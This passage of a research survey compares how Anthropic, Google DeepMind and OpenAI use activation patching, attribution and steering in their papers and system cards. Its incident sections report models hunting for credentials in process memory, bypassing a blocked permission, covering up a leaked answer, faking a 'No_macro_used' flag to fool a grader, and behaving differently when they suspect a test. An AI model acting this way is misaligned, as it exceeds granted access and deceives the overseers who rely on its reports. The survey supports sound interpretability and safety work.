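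Labs can still use these experiments to spot unreliable methods. If a method gives misleading results on a model with a known circuit, its users have little reason to trust it on a model that nobody understands. A good score on a small model is weaker evidence than a bad one, because larger models may contain more backup components and more directions for a search to exploit. To find out which method helps most in an open-ended investigation, researchers would need to plant a problem in a model and compare how often teams with different tools find it.

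## Observation: which methods the labs' own research papers use

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published experiments that change activations inside their own models. In 2023 they were patching whole attention heads. By 2025 they were working with learned features, and by 2026 with directions that represent single words.

### Patching heads in Chinchilla

Most early patching studies used GPT-2 or models not much larger, and it was unclear how well the method would work at greater scale. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and five colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, tried it on the company's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla.

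The researchers gave Chinchilla multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from school biology to accounting. The model has to find the right answer and then name its letter. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion parameters did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, but got 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The smaller model seemed to know some answers without being able to turn them into letters, so the researchers looked for the parts of Chinchilla that turn answers into letters.

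Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. To avoid patching them all, Lieberum and colleagues first calculated how strongly each one pushes the output directly towards the correct letter. The final residual stream is a sum, so this takes no intervention:

direct effect = (component's output · direction for the correct letter) / size of the final stream

They subtracted the average for all four letters to remove components that only make the model more likely to answer with some letter. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects.

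They then patched each of those 45 components, copying its activation from one question into a run on another question with a different correct letter, and measured how much this shifted the model toward the first question's letter. They drew the two questions independently, so the prompts shared little except their format, unlike the sentences about John and Mary. When they patched all 45 components together and counted the first question's letter as correct, the model recovered most of its accuracy.

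The patches also revealed a head in layer 24 whose total effect was far larger than its direct effect. It carries information about the content of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, where "correct letter" heads use it to find the matching letter. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for this, but suggested that later layers might reduce overconfidence in the answer, or that mixing activations from two prompts might have side effects.

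To learn what the correct letter heads respond to, the researchers used singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Patching only the parts of the heads' queries and keys that lie along three of these directions worked as well as patching the full queries and keys. The researchers guessed that the directions represent an item's place in a list, but tests with other labels showed that this was only partly right. When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads did not seem to help at all.

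Distributed alignment search (DAS) would have been a natural choice here, and Lieberum and colleagues call it the method most similar to theirs. They preferred SVD because it finds directions without using the hypothesis, so it is less likely to produce one that fits the hypothesis by accident, though it may miss a direction that matters. Their worry about accidental fits was reasonable, since Makelov and colleagues later used DAS to find a direction in GPT-2 Small that worked mainly by activating a dormant pathway.

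They describe their test of the 45 components as a simplified version of causal scrubbing. The test checks whether these components carry the answer, but not whether each one computes what the researchers think it does.

### Anthropic's graphs and the experiments that test them

Two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025 use features instead of attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then a commercial model.

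The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs from their input. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to interpret.

For each prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. On that prompt, the replacement then gives exactly the same output as Claude. With the attention patterns held fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones:

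contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

An attribution graph shows the most important of these contributions. The calculation uses gradients, as attribution patching for connections does, but the direct contributions are exact for the replacement model. Because the replacement model may not closely resemble Claude, Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Claude itself.

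One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph indicated that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then ran a prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features in the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

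This is very close to an interchange intervention. The Oakland prompt is the source, the Dallas prompt is the base, and a two-step algorithm predicts the new answer. But an interchange intervention uses the value from the source run unchanged, while Lindsey and colleagues adjusted the strength of the features. For example, to make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym, they had to set the synonym features to six times their natural activation. This shows that the features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at their normal strength.

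In their poetry experiment, the researchers found that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", are sometimes active before it begins the second line. They injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the injection had an effect only at the line break, which supports the idea that Claude plans the rhyme there. They found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated.

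### How strong are these tests?

Ameisen and colleagues call their intervention "constrained patching". They change a feature's contribution over a range of layers, block the change's knock-on effects within that range, and keep the attention patterns fixed. The direct effects within the range must therefore match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to the effect on Claude's output.

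Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which also made the interventions more likely to succeed. But they had settled the feature labels and groups before running the interventions, so they could not adjust these to fit the results.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by ranking pairs of features by how much one should influence the other, then comparing this with the effect of removing the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. Predictions were good one layer after a change but got worse with each further layer. Even accurate graphs may not be informative. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

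Attribution graphs can fail on multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model identified B as the right option. That step depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graphs take as given. The Chinchilla study had explained part of this step two years earlier by patching heads and examining their attention patterns. Features gave Anthropic a finer view of the MLPs, but the graphs missed something about attention that patching could detect.

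### One prompt and two completions at OpenAI

OpenAI's December 2025 study, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing), compares two completions of the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without it. It does not use a matched second prompt.

OpenAI's researchers had previously compared a model before and after harmful training, picked the SAE features whose activations differed most, and tested those features by steering. This method requires two closely related models, while attribution requires only the misbehaving one. The feature that changed most also may not be the one that causes the behaviour.

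The change from prompts to completions also affects what the method can swap. A language model reads the prompt before it writes the completion, so the activations on the prompt are the same for both completions. There is no "clean" activation to copy in. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead ask what would happen if a feature took its average value over many other prompts, which is mean ablation. They measure the log loss of a completion, which is higher when the model finds that completion less likely, and estimate:

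rise in loss ≈ −(gradient along the feature) × (activation along the feature − its average)

The formula has the same structure as Nanda's, with an average in place of the second prompt. A positive estimate means the feature made the completion more likely. The researchers average the estimates over all the tokens in the prompt, then subtract the figure for the good completion from that for the bad one. This example uses invented numbers for two features, one representing outrage and the other English text.

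| Feature | Activation minus average | Gradient, bad completion | Gradient, good completion | Estimate, bad | Estimate, good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| English text | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The feature for English helps both completions equally, so it cancels out of the comparison, even though its effect on each is larger. The logit difference also cancels shared effects, but it compares two single words, whereas the comparison here is between whole answers.

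The team relies on estimates because it typically uses a sparse autoencoder with 2 million features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention integrated gradients and relevance propagation as possible refinements but used the simple version.

### A feature behind two kinds of bad answer

In the first of two case studies, OpenAI's researchers examined a model that had become more broadly misaligned after they trained it to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions and kept the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. Many of these features were close to words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". In the second case study, they used 148 pairs to examine a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

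They checked the features by steering. Suppressing a feature in the misbehaving model should reduce the behaviour, and activating it in a separate, well-behaved model should produce it. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade the misalignment in the first study's new completions. In both studies, features chosen by attribution were more likely to steer the models, and had a larger average effect, than features chosen by differences in activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not find this surprising, because attribution, unlike the older method, is designed to find causes.

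Activating the same feature produced the largest increase in both studies, 53% for misalignment and 40% for undesirable validation. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature because it responds most strongly to long political arguments and steering with it produces aggressive and inflammatory text.

Steering shows that the feature can cause bad answers, but not that it was active when the model originally gave them. Attribution accounts for how active the feature was on the actual prompts, but only estimates its effect. Together they make a better case than either would alone. The study doesn't compare the estimates with exact ablations, so it doesn't show how accurate they were. The method also uses only activations on the prompt, at one middle layer, and could miss a feature that becomes active while the model is writing its answer.

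Dupre la Tour and Mossing say they use the "standard formulation" of attribution in language models, citing Nanda, Marks and Syed. They explain why they prefer attribution to differences in activation, but they do not justify the formula itself. They treat it as established, although one of its sources was a post about an unfinished project and another came out of a hackathon.

### Testing circuits in OpenAI's sparse models

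Mossing had also worked on OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, published a month earlier. In that paper, Gao and colleagues mostly used ablation. For each of 20 small Python tasks, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. At the same task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

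When Gao and colleagues used gradient attribution to choose which parts to keep, they got much larger circuits than with the trained mask. This doesn't contradict the December study, which needed a list of promising features to test. Ranking errors matter more for a minimal circuit because it must contain every essential part and nothing else.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, including the patching by hand.

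The researchers also tested an explanation by using it to predict a mistake. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. If that is right, a long list should dilute the signal. The complete model did begin to close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the finding was not limited to the sparse model.

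In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues transferred a patch from one model to another. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. They took the difference that a single quotation mark makes to one channel of the sparse model, translated it, and added it to the ordinary model. Adding the difference at full strength amounts to patching the channel completely. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

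They think full confidence in a circuit will ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing, so they do not regard any of these tests as final.

### Swapping one concept for another

Anthropic's researchers used swaps again in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that Claude models hold a small set of concepts in a form that many parts of the model can use, similar to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think exists in the brain.

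To find these concepts, the researchers introduced the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it gives a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to output that word, either immediately or later. The researchers calculate the directions from gradients averaged over 1,000 prompts, which is meant to separate a general tendency to output a word from the concept's role in a particular sentence.

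Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds it in the middle layers. The researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged. Claude's answer changed to 6.

The similarity to DAS is clearest in the formulas. Let h be the activation, V the two word directions, and c the amount of each direction in h. As before, R holds the directions DAS has learned.

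concept swap: new h = h + V × (c with its two entries exchanged − c)

DAS: new h = h + Rᵀ(R × source activation − R × h)

Both replace only the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions, and both test a prediction, here that the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. On 50 questions of this kind, with the replacement concept chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These percentages loosely resemble an interchange intervention accuracy.

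However, an interchange intervention copies the new values from a run on a real prompt about ants, while a concept swap rearranges values already in the run about spiders. The swap may create a state that no prompt would produce, which is the problem Grant and colleagues studied. The swaps also changed activations at every position in the prompt, often across a band of layers, so they give less evidence of where the model uses a concept than a patch at one place does.

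Concept swaps also have an advantage over DAS. They use lens directions that are fixed before anyone decides what to swap, whereas DAS trains its directions to make the swaps succeed. DAS often scores higher, but a 70% success rate with concept swaps is harder to dismiss as the result of training.

### Checks on the swaps

A swap might work only because the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6", in which case the researchers would be inserting the answer. To test this, they compared swapping the concept with swapping the answer at different depths. The concept swap took effect about 17% earlier at the median, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

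They also tested whether the same swap works for many questions. Exchanging France for China changed the capital, the language and the continent, as predicted. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps made the predicted answer the most likely one. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present, and those with number words failed especially often. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace or represent them along directions that the lens doesn't detect.

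When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's activations as it read a Spanish passage, Claude changed its answer to a question about a famous author who wrote in the passage's language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. With the same patch, Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages. It is strong evidence that different tasks use the information in different ways, because a patch that merely damaged the model would probably have disrupted both.

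The researchers also built directions for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each one into a part that the lens directions accounted for and a remainder. The first part made up about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it gave the predicted answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, its success rate fell to 6%.

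The researchers used ordinary activation patching to check the lens. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Patching confirmed that the model used each number at those depths.

### Whom the labs cite

The labs' papers do not all credit the same people for these methods. Lieberum and colleagues credit Wang and Meng for patching and trace the general idea to Pearl. They also cite Redwood's causal scrubbing and several papers by Geiger, but not Vig and colleagues. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention newer refinements of attribution, but not Google DeepMind's version, AtP\*. Gao and colleagues do cite AtP\*.

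Ameisen and colleagues credit the core of their graphs to a 2024 paper on transcoders by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda. Anthropic's researchers say the closest precedent for their workspace study comes from research on the logit lens, an earlier way to read words from a model's activations. In that research, Li and colleagues decoded the unspoken step in a two-step question and patched along the decoded direction. Concept swaps thus resemble interchange interventions but did not come directly from causal abstraction.

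Methods have also moved out of the labs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that makes attribution graphs for open models. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project with the research group Decode. Neuronpedia, a website where users can explore these graphs, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

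### Six methods at three labs

In the table, "as published" and "altered" are the top two grades on the adoption scale. "No use" means the named paper does not run the method. It combines the two lowest grades, "cited only" and "absent", because a passing citation elsewhere would be enough to move a lab from "absent" to "cited only".

| Method | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
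| Causal mediation analysis | Cited only: Mueller and colleagues | Altered: Lieberum and colleagues | No use: Dupre la Tour and Mossing |
| Activation patching | As published: *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*; altered: Lindsey and colleagues | As published: Lieberum and colleagues | As published: Gao and colleagues |
| Path patching | Altered: Ameisen and colleagues | Altered: Lieberum and colleagues | No use: Gao and colleagues |
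| Attribution patching | Altered: Ameisen and colleagues | Altered: Kramár and colleagues | Altered: Dupre la Tour and Mossing |
| Causal scrubbing | No use: Lindsey and colleagues | Altered: Lieberum and colleagues | Altered: Gao and colleagues |
| DAS | No use: *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Cited only: Lieberum and colleagues | No use: Gao and colleagues |

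A few of these grades are debatable. The Chinchilla study separates direct from total effects, as mediation analysis does, but calculates the direct effects from the residual stream. That calculation also substitutes for path patching to the output. Anthropic's constrained patching limits indirect effects over a range of layers, whereas path patching isolates a single connection. Anthropic's grade for mediation analysis depends on one employee, Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the 2024 history.

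Google DeepMind's grades come from papers published in 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to what its staff do now. The lab's researchers have since taken part in outside work, such as the replications of attribution graphs and Venhoff and colleagues' study of reasoning models, but that work doesn't show which methods they use on the company's current Gemini models. OpenAI's column is based on two publications from the end of 2025 that share an author, so it wouldn't show whether another team there regularly uses path patching.

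Causal scrubbing is especially likely to go unreported, because a team that got a poor score for a promising circuit would have little reason to publish the result. The lack of DAS at Anthropic is somewhat more informative. DAS was designed for cases like the workspace study, which needed directions for particular concepts and predictions about what would happen when they changed, but the researchers got their directions from averaged gradients and simple probes instead.

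## Observation: causal tests in model release and incident reports

Researchers writing a paper can choose behaviours that suit their methods, but a team reviewing a model before release has to explain whatever the model did, and in less time. Anthropic first gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the safety report six weeks later.

Labs call these reports system cards. OpenAI and Google also publish them, and *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares their cards with Anthropic's. Simula set out to judge how transparent and verifiable the cards are, not how each company tests its models' activations. Anthropic's cards can show that a method is routine at Anthropic, but calling it standard practice would require evidence from at least one other lab. Anthropic's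 cards also provide no basis for grading OpenAI's or Google's use of the method.

Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Mythos Preview (April 2026) describe causal tests in detail. The company has since released more models, including those in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and its practice may have changed.

### A tool that returned the wrong number

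Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes a model that misreported what its tools had returned. In one test, the correct answer to a maths problem was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude said it had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers suspected that Claude was lying.

Anthropic's researchers computed an attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to an output, and found two competing routes. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result, while an "ends in 91" feature had been active since Claude read the question, before it called the tool. Claude attended to both and gave the earlier answer. Anthropic concluded that Claude had reported its own calculation without planning to deceive. Features for deception became active after Claude had answered, which suggests that it registered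 the discrepancy only then.

The graph changed the diagnosis from a lie to something closer to a slip, which matters to a team judging whether a model is honest. But the only causal evidence is attribution. Lindsey and colleagues had treated such graphs as hypotheses and tested them by changing features in Claude, and the account of this case includes no such test. A swap would have been easy to design. The researchers could have run a similar question whose answer ends in 37, copied the activations from that question's tokens into the rigged run, and checked whether Claude then reported a number ending in 37.

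### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

A model may behave well in a safety test because it has recognised the test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, researchers looked for signs of this in automated audits, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing. They found signs in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly without any mention in the text, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. They found signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company.

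To learn whether the suspicion affected behaviour, they used steering. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an agent recognises that someone is testing it, and subtracted the activations on one from those on the other. They then removed some of this difference from the model's activations during the audits. Leaving out the scaling, the change was:

new h = h − strength × (activations on "test" prompts − activations on matched prompts)

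Steering uses a difference in activations computed from other prompts, so unlike patching, it doesn't need a second version of the conversation under study, which may be thousands of tokens long.

The researchers steered an early version of Mythos Preview with three such directions, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. In each case, the model less often mentioned being tested, and its misaligned behaviour rose moderately. The largest effect was on its willingness to help with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. As a control, the researchers steered with differences between unrelated sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These had smaller effects or none distinguishable from noise. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

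Opus 4.6 had shown a similar pattern, and Anthropic offered two readings. The model might help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Or suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attempt. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the card, that this shouldn't be so difficult to test. One way would be to apply the same steering to real misuse attempts where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If the model became more helpful there too, the direction would have to affect something besides whether it suspects a test.

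### What an incident investigation needs

The Mythos Preview card also covers incidents from Anthropic's own coding sessions. In one, a user asked an early version to fix a bug and push a signed commit, but the model lacked the credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for tokens and tried to extract them from the memory of a running process.

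To assess a case like this, investigators need to know how the model represented its situation and whether it would have acted the same way if that representation had been different. Reading activations can help with the first question, but answering the second requires some kind of intervention.

However, an incident provides only one transcript, with no matched transcript in which the model behaved well. For this case and others, Anthropic cut the transcript off just before the bad action and let the model continue it many times. The researchers could then measure how often the bad action occurred and try to change that rate by steering.

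A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched for credentials. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered it and tried ordinary means instead. Adding a moderate amount of the feature also reduced the searching, because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the action and its bad connotation. A researcher who had only ablated the feature would have concluded that it promotes the searching, while amplifying it alone would have suggested the opposite. Whether a feature was active during an incident is therefore a poor guide to its effect.

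The team ran a broader experiment on destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked to delete. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made these actions more common, while steering towards frustration, paranoia or careful personalities such as "perfectionist" made them rarer. The researchers think the model deliberates less in a positive state. In transcripts without steering, positive emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. This is some evidence against the usual objection that the model may not use the direction without steering, although a correlation can't settle the matter.

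Researchers relied on reading activations for the most serious incidents. In one, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. It submitted the leaked number and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. This timing suggests that the search was accidental and the cover-up deliberate, but nobody intervened on those features to see whether the cover-up depended on them.

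In another case, the task forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. Its activations suggested that it was trying to fool a grader. Anthropic said it hadn't tested whether this hidden awareness of a grader had any causal effect. The same problem came up with later models. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports from the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that about 24% of training episodes in high-risk coding environments showed hidden awareness of grading, with 6% actively exploitative. It adds that the awareness affected how the model presented its work and not the code itself. The percentages measure how often the awareness was present and don't measure its effects.

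### Monitoring, and what decides a release

In these cards, internals are more routinely used for monitoring, which involves no intervention. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled transcripts throughout the later stages of training, flagged those where a chosen feature, such as one for deception, reached the top 1% of its usual range, and sometimes fixed training problems it found this way. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists feature monitoring as part of a follow-up on deception by omission. Neither the Opus 4.6 card nor the Mythos Preview card lists activation patching among its recurring methods.

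Few releases, if any, seem to have depended on a causal test. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking skill, which the company measured from the model's behaviour. The misalignment case in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The alignment assessment, the part of the system cards that contains the interpretability work, supports one of four parts of the third claim. The report also lists as a limitation that models may suspect they are being tested more often than the company believes.

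### Activations translated into words

Many of the readings in these investigations came from models that describe activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set out how Anthropic trains them. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original:

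variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activation / squared distance of the original from the average activation)

The numerator and denominator are both averages over many activations. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. But descriptions can score well without being true, and many of their specific claims were false. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a source that the passage didn't mention. The researchers therefore looked for themes that recurred over several tokens, and checked their main findings about Opus 4.6 in other ways.

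| What the descriptions suggested | How the researchers checked | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude had planned to rhyme with "rabbit" | Rewrote the description to be about a mouse and steered with the difference | Steering |
| Claude answered English prompts in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker | Changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the prompt; searched the training data | Prompt change, training data |
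| Claude reported 491 because it had already worked out the answer | Computed an attribution graph | Attribution |
| Claude had registered that even numbers earn a reward | Rewrote "reward" as "penalty" and steered with the difference | Steering |
| Claude suspected a test | Compared tests with real use, steered, and made prompts more realistic | Steering, prompt change |

The check on Russian is the most convincing. Claude still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the mention of vodka wasn't the cause. They guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the replies in the original language, and they later found such examples. The autoencoder helped them form this guess, but they could confirm it from the training data without trusting the autoencoder.

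Steering with a rewritten description is less independent, because the second half of the autoencoder produces the direction. The rhyme is also a fairly easy test, since a direction built from the word "mouse" might just make that word more likely. The reward experiment avoids this problem. Its prompt asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. Steering from "reward" towards "penalty" produced more odd numbers than a random direction did, although the edit didn't specify odd or even numbers. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

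### The one patch

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did try a patch on the rhyme, and reported it in an appendix. Instead of adding a direction, they replaced the whole activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the "mouse" description, scaled to the original length:

steering: new h = h + strength × length of h × (direction from "rabbit" to "mouse")

patching: new h = length of h × (direction of the activation rebuilt from the "mouse" description)

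On Opus 4.6, steering worked about half the time, but the patch didn't change the rhyme. On the older Haiku 3.5, the same kind of patch consistently produced "mouse" when applied at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning features.

They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter most at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost when the activation is rebuilt. In the first two cases, the description would have correctly reported a plan, but the model wouldn't have depended on that one copy of it. Steering alone would have hidden this, because a strong enough push can change the rhyme from a place where replacing the activation can't. On the scale of adoption, this test is an altered form of activation patching, since the new value came from edited text and not from a run on another prompt.

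The paper also gives a reason patching is rare in this work. Editing a sentence is simpler than activation patching, which requires someone to write a counterfactual prompt. Such a prompt is hard to write when an auditor has one strange transcript and only a vague idea of what went wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared tools on an open-ended task, which the benchmarks lack. They asked AI agents with different tools to investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But agents that could search the early training documents did well without either tool, because the documents described the biases.

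### Changing the prompt instead

Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" in the input is also an intervention. In Pearl's terms, changing the input and rerunning the model measures the total effect, while patching measures the part of that effect that passes through one location in the model.

In an invented example, a model cheats in 12 of 30 runs when its prompt mentions a reward, and in 3 of 30 when an unrelated sentence of the same length replaces the mention. The total effect is 30 percentage points. A researcher then keeps the mention but replaces one layer's activations at those tokens with activations from the run without it, and the model cheats in 6 of 30 runs. The patch removes 20 of the 30 points, so about two thirds of the effect depends on that layer's activations at those tokens.

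An investigator who wants to know whether the reward caused the cheating can stop after the first step, changing the prompt. This requires no access to the model's internals, and the model computes all its own activations, which avoids the problem of unnatural states. Prompt changes are therefore a strong alternative to patching, but one edit can change several things. When Anthropic's researchers rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests, they may also have changed the tone or the difficulty. A prompt change also can't separate two causal routes that start from the same words, such as a model's understanding of a request and its suspicion that the request is a test.

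In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used prompt changes to grade tools that read activations. Adam Karvonen was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and his three co-authors were at the company. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt and has one AI model look for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should make the error go away.

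Predictions were scored against these measured results. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the transcript, the behaviour and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. Each tool had helped in earlier contests with deliberately altered models.

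None of the predictors given tools beat the one that saw only the transcript. This held across two target models and three families of predictor, despite various attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. The tools sometimes helped. In the coding case, the autoencoder's description showed that Gemma was predicting a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the parameter names. But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Most described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see, and almost none described one as causing the other.

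Karvonen and colleagues caution that real audits differ from this test. Most of the behaviours tested were simple mistakes or odd choices, whereas system cards cover behaviours such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. Auditors also tend to select unusually specific or surprising outputs, and they often want to know what the model believed, regardless of what would have happened otherwise.

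The researchers themselves explain why the last point is a weaker defence than it appears. In the Mythos Preview audit, the model tried to get around a blocked permission, and the readings suggested that it represented its workaround as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it represented the workaround as wrong, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations, but admit it is often hard to design a change that isolates the suspected cause. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what a careful reader could learn from the transcript alone.

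All three tools only read activations, so the negative result is not evidence against patching or steering. If anything, it strengthens the case for them, since the missing information was causal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had hoped that future models might predict the outcome of a patching experiment without anyone running it. Karvonen and colleagues made some progress on the equivalent task for prompts by training two Qwen models on CHIVE's results. Both models became much better at predicting how prompt edits would change their own behaviour, even in a type of test left out of training. Training a model to predict the results of patching would take a similar collection of results, and only the labs have the access needed to produce one for the most capable models.

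## Testimony: what researchers say and where they have worked

Publications show which methods the labs used, but seldom why they passed over the others. Staff at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have publicly explained what they now want from interpretability. Both explanations came after the teams had changed their approach, so they may make the decisions seem tidier than they were.

### Google DeepMind's advice to start simple

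In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Conmy, Kramár and five others announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks a safety problem, finds a "proxy task" on today's models that gives measurable feedback on it, and tries the simplest methods first: prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. It recommends more complicated methods only once these have failed.

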